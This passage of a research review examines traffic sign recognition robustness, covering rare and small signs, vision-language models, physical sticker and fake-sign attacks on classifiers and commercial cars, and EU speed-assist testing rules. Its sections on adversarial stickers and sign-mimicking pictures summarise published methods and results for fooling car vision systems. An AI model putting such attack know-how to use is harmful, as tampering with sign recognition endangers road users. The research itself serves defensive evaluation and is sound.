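Zhao and colleagues call a class rare if it has fewer than 40 test images, or fewer than 50 in a second version of the test. Since they split all classes in the same proportion, a class with 40 test images has about 177 training images (own calculation). Many real signs are much rarer than this. CLIP scored 92.9% on rare classes, far above the ZOD baseline's average of 65.4% on its ten rarest classes, but the ZOD classes may have had fewer examples and harder images.

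Overall accuracy can hide problems with rare signs. MobileNetV3, a small network for devices with little computing power, slightly beat ResNet50 on the full test but was 2.9 percentage points worse on rare classes.

The fourth test uses images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels. The researchers call this "low clarity", but the test selects images only by size and doesn't separate out fog, glare or dirt. In a ZOD frame, a 0.6 m sign would be this small from about 37 m away. Accuracy on these images fell by 2.2 points for CLIP and 8.3 for MAE. Macro F1 fell much more for some models, including ResNet50, where it dropped from 85.7% to 75.5%. Small images therefore seem particularly difficult in the less common classes.

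Another experiment tested whether models classify signs better when each class is described in words, including where the sign usually stands and what rule it expresses. Without training on signs, the vision-language models did badly. CLIP recognised 6.6% of the signs from class names alone and 9.7% with full descriptions. Training with descriptions raised LLaVA's accuracy from 94.1% to 97.0%. But when CLIP had trained on class names only, adding the descriptions at test time lowered its accuracy from 95.5% to 67.4%. The researchers point out that these experiments measure classification and don't directly test whether a model understands traffic rules.

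All four vision-language models date from 2021 to 2023, so their low scores without training are weak evidence of what current models can do. Model size is also a practical obstacle because it slows processing. On a powerful graphics card, CLIP processed 294 images a second and ResNet50 434, but LLaVA processed only 8.

### Thirty-four signs on a university campus

Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on the road, driving a vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner for about 1.4 km on university roads with bends, junctions and roundabouts. CLIP classified each detected sign, LLaVA described in text the rule it expresses, and the software placed the label and the description on a 3D map. The finished map has 34 signs.

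This shows that the parts can work together, but the researchers don't report how many of the 34 labels were correct or how many signs the system missed. Even if all 34 were correct, the rule of three would only put the error rate below about 9%. Mapping is also less demanding than driving, because the software can combine many views of a sign and a person can correct mistakes before anyone uses the map.

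### Signs that somebody has altered

Unlike degraded and foreign signs, adversarial examples are designed to cause errors. In a digital image, an attacker can change every pixel slightly. On a real sign, the change has to still work despite printing, changing light and a moving camera, so researchers usually test larger, more visible changes, such as stickers.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the model gives a wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, the answer the attacker wanted. Its meaning depends on what counts as one test. A success rate of 60% per video frame could mean that the model misreads six out of ten signs in every frame, or every sign in 60% of the frames as the car approaches. In the second case, a system that combines frames might still identify the signs correctly.

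In *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion for Real-Time Traffic Sign Recognition in Adverse Environments*, Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that their network was only 52.8% accurate under digital changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, even though these changes were about a tenth as large as those Dankworth and colleagues allowed. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent, so this one may not be exact.

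In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues attracted attention by fooling a network with printed stickers on real signs. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), note that the network was very shallow. They trained 11 larger networks on GTSRB and tested them with ordinary-looking stickers on five classes of sign.

Random stickers caused no significant drop in accuracy, even when up to five of them covered as much as 20% of the sign. This is reassuring, since most stickers on real signs are there by chance. Stickers placed to cause errors were far more harmful, and they often affected several networks. Positions chosen using one network, ResNet18, reduced the average accuracy of all 11 networks to 30.3%.

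They then put real stickers on real signs and filmed them with a phone on the dashboard, starting from 50 m away. The table gives the share of video frames that the networks classified correctly.

| | 30 km/h | Give way | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stickers | 97.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Method of Eykholt and colleagues | 29.2% | 67.1% | 100% | 72.0% | 1.1% |
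| General-purpose printed patch | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Ordinary stickers, chosen positions | 0.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 5.2% | 0.7% |

None of the alterations worked on the stop sign, probably because either its shape or its text is enough to identify it, whereas a 30 sign differs from an 80 sign in only one digit. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that hiding a sign's important features matters more than adding an eye-catching pattern.

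If a sticker hides the only digit that distinguishes two speed limits, a person can't read the sign either, so the network's error doesn't show a weakness specific to networks. Bayzidi and colleagues did not compare the networks with people. The give-way result is more worrying, because a driver can usually recognise that sign by its outline even when part of it is covered.

The field test was also small. The researchers hand-picked two or three networks for each sign, and frames from a single approach to a sign are not independent. None of the networks had trained on images with stickers, though the researchers expect such training would help.

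One version of the experiment also tested attribution maps, by hiding the regions that a map had marked as important and measuring how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell less than in the strongest version, and the gap was much larger for some networks than for others. The researchers suggest using this gap to compare attribution methods, since a good map should mark the regions that a network depends on most.

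### Pictures that a car mistakes for a sign

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested pictures that look like advertising or graffiti to people but that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign. In physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels, the pictures had an average success rate of 83.3%, about 3.6 times the rate of the best comparable earlier method. The pictures also worked on two commercial cars.

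The 83.3% figure can't be compared with the sticker results, because it measures how often a model detects a sign that isn't there. The models are also detectors rather than classifiers.

Ma and colleagues asked people what they saw, and 68% of participants took the earlier method's pictures for real traffic signs. A model that agrees with most people hasn't made a meaningful error, so those pictures should not count as successful attacks. Success rates reported without a human comparison may therefore be too high.

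Defences have so far made attacks less successful but have not stopped them. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) combined three protective steps with a vote over consecutive frames, and lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. The study also weighted errors by their risk, which few papers on altered signs do.

### Does one kind of robustness predict another?

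The results for TS-1M suggest that it does, at least for models that differ in general quality. Ranking all 19 models by accuracy on small images gives an order very similar to ranking them by accuracy on held-out datasets. The rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. For small images and rare classes, it is 0.82 (we calculated both figures). CLIP comes first in every ranking, and MAE is last or next to last.

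Some of this agreement arises because the small images and the rare classes come from the same main test set and can share images. The correlation also doesn't hold for every model. BLIP ranks second on small images but eleventh on held-out datasets.

Training against one particular problem transfers much less well. Adversarial training, which is meant to protect against small pixel changes, did nothing for heavy rain in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' experiment. Training on noise, blur and rain didn't prepare the networks in the Austrian and German study for a slightly different pictogram. Robustness to one kind of change is therefore little reason to expect robustness to another, unless the model is also better in general.

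Random and deliberate damage have different effects even when they look alike. Random stickers hardly affected Bayzidi and colleagues' networks, but a similar number of the same stickers in chosen positions made the networks fail on most signs. Averaging results over random damage therefore measures typical performance, not the worst case that an attacker looks for.

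## Tests on cars and what a benchmark leaves out

Most of the laboratory tests measured a classifier or a detector by itself. In a car, that model is one part of a sign recognition system, and the driver sees only what the system displays. The model may misread a sign in several frames without changing the display. The display can also be wrong when the classifier has read every sign correctly, for example because a sign was meant for another road.

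### From the camera to the dashboard

Carmakers rarely publish their designs, but a typical system handles a sign in seven steps:

1. A camera behind the windscreen records the road, often at about 20 frames a second.
2. A detector searches each frame for signs and draws a box around each one.
3. The software cuts out the box and scales it to the size that the classifier expects.
4. The classifier assigns the crop to a class, such as "speed limit 60".
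5. The system combines the answers from several frames.
6. It decides whether the sign applies to this car, and may compare the sign with a speed limit stored in a digital map.
7. It displays the result, warns the driver, or changes the car's speed.

Some designs merge the middle steps. YOLO, a popular family of detectors, finds and classifies signs in a single pass.

A test on GTSRB covers only the fourth step. The benchmark's builders drew the boxes around the signs by hand, a detector's job in a car, and they shuffled the test images, so a classifier can't combine several views of one sign. The hand-drawn boxes were also more accurate than a detector's would be. The committee that won in 2011 failed on two signs whose boxes were inaccurate, and a car's classifier has to cope with misplaced boxes all the time.

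The sixth step causes errors that no crop classifier could avoid. In several European countries, lorries carry a disc on the back showing their own maximum speed. A crop of this disc can look just like one of a real speed limit sign, so the system has to use the surroundings or the disc's movement to tell them apart. The problem is common enough for inventors to patent solutions, such as the one in the European Patent Office's *Road sign classification in a surrounding area of a motor vehicle* (2021). Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of an owner's manual, warns drivers about signs attached to other vehicles and signs that stand between the main road and an exit.

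Heidemann and colleagues pointed out that how much an error matters depends on what the car finally does. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives cars safety ratings, has a test protocol called *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* that separates functions that tell the driver the speed limit from those that warn a driver who exceeds it and those that control the speed.

### Why signs cover under 1% of the frame

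In a GTSRB crop with a 10% margin on each side, a round sign fills about 55% of the image (π/4 divided by 1.2²). In a full camera frame, it fills almost nothing. ZOD's camera has about 8 million pixels, and a sign 0.6 m wide is roughly 1,100/*d* pixels wide at a distance of *d* metres. A round sign therefore covers about π/4 × (1,100/*d*)² pixels:

| Distance | Width of the sign | Share of the frame |
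|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 22 pixels | 0.005% |
| 20 m | 55 pixels | 0.03% |
| 10 m | 110 pixels | 0.12% |
| 5 m | 220 pixels | 0.5% |

The sign would reach 1% at about 3.4 m, by which point a roadside sign is usually beside the car. These figures are rough, but a different lens would not change the conclusion much.

A detector has to find the few pixels that show a sign without mistaking anything else for one. At 20 frames a second, a car's camera records 72,000 frames an hour. A detector that raised a false alarm in one frame in 10,000 would report about seven nonexistent signs an hour. GTSRB can't measure this kind of error because every image in it contains a sign.

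### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the cars are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. There were five functions to attack, because one car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one, which they call C2, recognised both.

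The researchers used stickers meant to hide a sign from the detector. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each sticker to fool one of two public detectors, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and then tried it on the cars. They chose three attack methods that had already fooled models other than the models used to design the attacks: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They tested each of the 30 combinations of five functions, three methods and two detectors three times.

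The researchers drove at 5 mph across the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. A driver needs to be shown a stop sign before the car passes it, but a speed limit only at the moment of passing, because the new limit applies from there.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | C2, stop sign | The other four functions |
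|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 3 with Faster R-CNN, 0 of 3 with YOLO | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 3 with Faster R-CNN, 3 of 3 with YOLO | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the two attacks that worked did so every time, and C2's driver would have received no warning of the stop sign in any of the six runs.

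The original scores poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had by far the highest score and had previously fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest score, yet it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. In Bayzidi and colleagues' field test, the stop sign was the only sign that none of the stickers could disguise. Those stickers had to make a classifier choose the wrong class, whereas the attacks on the cars only had to stop a detector from finding the sign.

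### How far the result generalises

None of the three methods had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. On the original models, their versions worked about as well as the originals or better: 60.5% for RP2 (63.5% in its paper), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%). Faulty copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

Three runs per combination is a small number. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs in about 5% of such tests. The researchers argue that there is no variation to analyse statistically, because each combination gave the same result in all three runs, but a longer test might still show some. Their better argument is that the car gets many chances to detect the sign during each approach, so a run contains more information than a single yes or no. More runs were also impractical, because testing one car already took over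 two hours, and the light would have changed completely during 30 runs per combination.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes sales of all five listed brands, although they tested only four. Leaving out the untested brand lowers the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is (calculated from their sales table). They also assume that every model of a brand has the same system as the model they tested.

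### A sign that the car remembers

The researchers suspected that the cars keep detected signs in memory, and tested this with unaltered signs. They parked the car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where the sign had been.

Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 and the two cars that recognised only speed limits displayed the new limit after passing the empty spot. C2 also kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot. All three did this in every run, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object between frames, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after it was last detected. Wang and colleagues conclude that these cars store a sign with its position and delete it only after passing it, however long that takes. They call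 this spatial memorization.

This makes a sign hard to hide, because a sticker that works for most of the approach still fails if the car detects the sign for one second. The researchers think memory may be a major reason the attacks rarely worked on the cars, but it can't be the whole explanation. The car that recognised only stop signs showed no memory, yet it resisted all six attacks. C2 remembered stop signs and was the only car that the attacks fooled. The cars' detectors presumably also differ in how sensitive they are to these stickers, which researchers can't examine from outside.

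Map data probably did not help the cars, since no map would show a temporary sign on the roof of a car park.

### Every moment or just one

The effects of such a memory can be worked out with simple probability. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of *n* moments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability *p*, independently of the others.

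To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at all *n* moments, which has probability *pⁿ*.

To make the car display a sign that doesn't exist, the attack has to succeed only once. If it has an independent probability *p* of succeeding at each of *n* moments, it fails at all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten moments, the results are:

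| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% | 1 − 0.1¹⁰, almost exactly 100% |
| *p* = 0.1 | 0.1¹⁰, one in ten billion | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% |

A model's score can overstate or understate the system's weakness, depending on the type of error. An attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames looks very effective in a laboratory test but would fail on about two out of three approaches. A fake sign that works in 10% of frames would fool the car on about two out of three approaches, even though it looks harmless in the laboratory.

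The same applies to accidental errors. A detector that misses a sign half the time would miss it at all ten moments in only about one in 1,000 approaches, but a single false alarm could put a nonexistent sign on the display. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by making the car store a sign only after several consistent detections, though this also makes it easier to hide a real sign as well as harder to fake one. The cars in the experiment needed only one second to store a sign. That is about 20 frames at a typical frame rate, so they may well have such a rule.

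Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that make the car confuse one sign with another, the kind of error GTSRB measures. They point out that the effect of memory would depend on whether a later answer replaces an earlier one. Accuracy on distant, small signs matters most if the car keeps its first answer, while for speed limits, accuracy on close, large signs matters most if the last answer replaces the others. GTSRB weights all 30 images of a sign equally, so its score doesn't match either design.

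### When the moments are not independent

The formulas assume that success at one moment doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. In practice, the sticker and the weather stay the same throughout the approach. Suppose a sticker hides the sign completely in nine out of ten lighting conditions and never works in the tenth. Its success rate at each moment is still 0.9, but it hides the sign on 90% of approaches, not the 35% the formulas give. Similarly, a fake sign that works perfectly in one out of ten conditions fools the car on 10% of approaches, not 65%.

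Shared conditions bring the results closer to the average success rate, but differences in distance push them further from it. Suppose a sticker always works in the far half of the approach and never in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but it never hides the sign for the whole approach, because the car always detects the sign in the near half. A fake sign with the same pattern always succeeds.

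For each of the 30 combinations in the car tests, the attack succeeded in either all three runs or none. This is consistent with attacks that either work throughout the approach or leave the car at least one clear chance to detect the sign, but three runs per combination aren't enough to measure how strongly an attack's success at one moment of the approach depends on its success at another.

### Recalculating the published success rates

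Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two measures that account for distance. Researchers first measure the average success rate per frame, *f*, in *k* distance ranges, such as 0–5 m and 5–10 m. The number of moments is *n* = *d*/(*v* × *t*), where *d* is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. Each range contains *n*/*k* moments, so the success rates for the whole system are:

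SysHA = *f*₁^(*n*/*k*) × *f*₂^(*n*/*k*) × … × *f*ₖ^(*n*/*k*) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)^(*n*/*k*) × (1 − *f*₂)^(*n*/*k*) × … × (1 − *f*ₖ)^(*n*/*k*) for appearing attacks, which fake a sign

If *f* is the same at every distance, these become the two simple formulas above. They still assume that the moments are independent.

With full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid the stop sign in 100% of frames at 25–30 m but in only 10% at 5–10 m, and the average over six ranges was 56.8%. At 30 mph, a car covers the 30 m in about 2.2 seconds. If the car needs a time *t* of one second to store a sign, SysHA is about 15%. If *t* is half a second, the car has twice as many chances to store the sign, and SysHA is about 2% (our calculation). The researchers know only that *t* is at most one second, so they averaged over 20 values of *t* and three speeds from 25 to 35 mph, which gave a SysHA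 of 6.6%.

| Hiding attack, full knowledge of the model | Average per frame | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The new measures can also reverse a comparison. SIB has one version for hiding signs and one for faking them. The hiding version succeeded about three times as often per frame, but the faking version had the higher success rate for the whole system, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. Another design feature raised the average success rate of fakes from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but the rate for the whole system was already 98.2% without it, which left little room to improve.

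The researchers calculated the figures for fake signs, because they tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Pictures that Ma and colleagues designed to pass for signs did work on two commercial cars, so such attacks are at least possible.

The researchers also tried the hiding attacks on six public models that the attacks weren't designed for. The average success rate was 39.1% per frame and 12.6% by SysHA. They consider the 12.6% similar to the 6.67% on real cars and take this as support for the role of memory. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the SysHA calculation assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the real cars were driven at 5 mph.

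The slow speed matters a lot in these formulas. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m and has 22 moments to detect the sign if *t* is one second. At 35 mph, it has about three. A sticker with *p* = 0.9 would succeed on 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph (our calculation), so some of the attacks that failed in the car park might work on a road. The slow speed also makes the two successful attacks more impressive, since C2 must have missed the stop sign almost continuously for about 20 seconds.

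### What European law requires

Attack studies measure what happens when somebody tampers with a sign. Before a car can go on sale in the European Union, it also has to pass a test with ordinary signs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, which displays the speed limit and either warns the driver about speeding or tries to hold the car to the limit. In the version of September 2023, the regulation has three tests of whether the car knows the limit:

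| Test | Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Signs with a number | At least three different signs, electronic ones included, at places that the car's map does not list as having them | The car displays the right limit within two seconds of passing each sign |
| Signs without a number, or with a crossed-out one | At least three different signs, electronic ones included | The same, when the car is above the limit |
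| Drive on public roads | 400 km, at least 15% of it in the dark, and at least 25% on each of three road types | The limit is right for at least 90% of the distance, and at least 80% on each road type |

The test drive covers urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar roads. It may end early, after more than 300 km, if the result is stable. The car has two seconds to display a new limit, during which it travels 72 m at 130 km/h.

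All of these requirements apply to the whole system. None sets a minimum accuracy for the classifier, and a car doesn't have to use a camera if it can learn the limits another way, such as from other vehicles. The first test uses signs at unmapped places to check that cars recognise temporary signs at roadworks.

The requirements also only apply in favourable conditions. The signs must have the standard design, size and position, with no significant damage and nothing covering them. The driver must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, and there must be no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The regulation excludes most of the problems that researchers simulate in the laboratory. Kia's manual lists many of the excluded conditions as reasons its system may fail, including dirty signs, bad weather, and speeds too high for the system to recognise a sign in time.

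GTSRB has a similar gap because its makers dropped signs that the camera recorded only briefly. A car could pass both the benchmark and the legal test and still have trouble with a sign that appears from behind a lorry.

Three signs are also a small sample. A system that recognised only 37% of signs would get all three right about 5% of the time. The regulation partly compensates by requiring manufacturers to document how the system handles all the other signs in its catalogue, which covers every member state. Manufacturers must also analyse difficult situations across the Union and keep the system reliable for 14 years after the car is built.

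Yan, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, tested one car under these rules in China. The car met the requirements but recognised the sign later at higher speeds.

### Right for 91% of the distance, wrong at one change in four

Thatcham Research, an independent British vehicle testing organisation, has since tested such systems in three cars in everyday use, as Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*. Thatcham measured accuracy both as the share of the distance over which the car displayed the right limit, as in the European rules, and as the share of speed limit changes that the car handled correctly. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* names the best and the worst car.

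| Car | Accuracy by distance | Accuracy by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 (best) | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS (worst) | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Both cars exceeded the European threshold of 90% by distance in Thatcham's drives, which were not official approval tests. But the MG was wrong at about one speed-limit change in four, and the BMW at about one in ten, even though Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors.

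The two measures differ because many errors don't last long. The MG displayed the wrong limit for 8.7% of the distance but mishandled 25.7% of the changes. If every wrong stretch began at a change, the average wrong stretch was about a third as long as the average stretch between two changes (8.7 / 25.7), and about a sixth as long for the BMW. Perhaps the cars corrected the display at the next sign, or the errors were concentrated in places where the limit changes often.

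Measuring by distance gives the most influence to long stretches of road, just as GTSRB's score gives it to common signs. A 300 m school zone makes up less than 0.1% of a 400 km drive, so a car could ignore the lower limit there, where speeding is especially dangerous, with almost no effect on its result. Measuring by change gives the school zone the same weight as a motorway, but it too counts all errors equally.

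All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. In a car that adjusts its cruising speed to the displayed limit, this could cause harsh braking or acceleration. An engineer at Thatcham told Awan that manufacturers should filter out limits that are not legal in the country. This is the same idea as rejecting impossible combinations of attributes and has the same weakness, since it would catch 15 mph but not a 30 misread as 60.

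These tests show how often the cars are wrong but not why. A car may have missed the sign, misread it, obeyed a sign for the exit, or relied on an outdated map. Three cars are also a small sample, although according to Autocar, Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. Thatcham wants regulators to add a test based on changes in the speed limit.

Sources disagree about whether the law covers new cars throughout the UK. Awan and Autocar say the technology has been mandatory in new cars in the EU and the UK since 2024. According to Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations*, the regulation applies only in the EU and Northern Ireland, but manufacturers tend to sell the same version in the rest of the UK to avoid the cost of a separate one.

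Safety ratings have not been much stricter than the law. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP had called the speed assistance in both the MG and the BMW's sister model "adequate" after a 60-mile drive and track tests. Euro NCAP is now introducing drives of about 1,200 miles through at least three countries. In the United States, the insurer-funded IIHS has published its own test procedure, *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026).

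### What a benchmark score could add to a safety case

To show that a car is safe, manufacturers follow standards for the development process as well as passing approval tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a function's limits rather than from a fault, typically a misread sign. Developers have to look for situations in which the function could become dangerous, including ones they have not yet thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard behind Heidemann and colleagues' repeated cycles of improvement, applies similar thinking to AI. It calls for specific safety requirements for training and test data, such as covering the conditions in which the car will drive.

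A benchmark score can support one step of such an argument. In an invented example, a system detects 97% of signs, classifies 99.5% of those correctly, and correctly decides whether the sign applies in 95% of the remaining cases. If we ignore memory and maps, the car gets 0.97 × 0.995 × 0.95 = 91.7% of signs right. A perfect classifier would raise this only to 92.2%, so developers can use a good classifier score to focus on detection and on deciding whether a sign applies, where most of the errors occur.

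The score would have to come from suitable data. GTSRB's German signs don't cover a European catalogue, and its crops come from a 2010 camera and human annotators rather than from the car's own camera and detector. Its test set is also too small, with only 421 signs. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 independent signs without an error.

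Image tests could be most useful where driving tests are impractical. Manufacturers have to document how their system handles every sign in the European catalogue, and a set of cropped images with many examples of each sign would be reasonable evidence for the classifier's part. Manufacturers could also repeat the test after every software update during the car's 14-year life, to check that improving recognition of one sign has not worsened recognition of another.

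The regulation lets a laboratory procedure replace the track tests if the manufacturer and the testers agree and the procedure has been shown to be equivalent. Shuffled crops would be unlikely to meet that condition, because the requirement concerns what the car displays within two seconds of passing a sign. Recorded video of complete approaches might meet it if the developer plays the video through the whole system. Researchers could also use such recordings to test whether a car should keep its first classification or its last, and how many consistent detections it should require before storing a sign.
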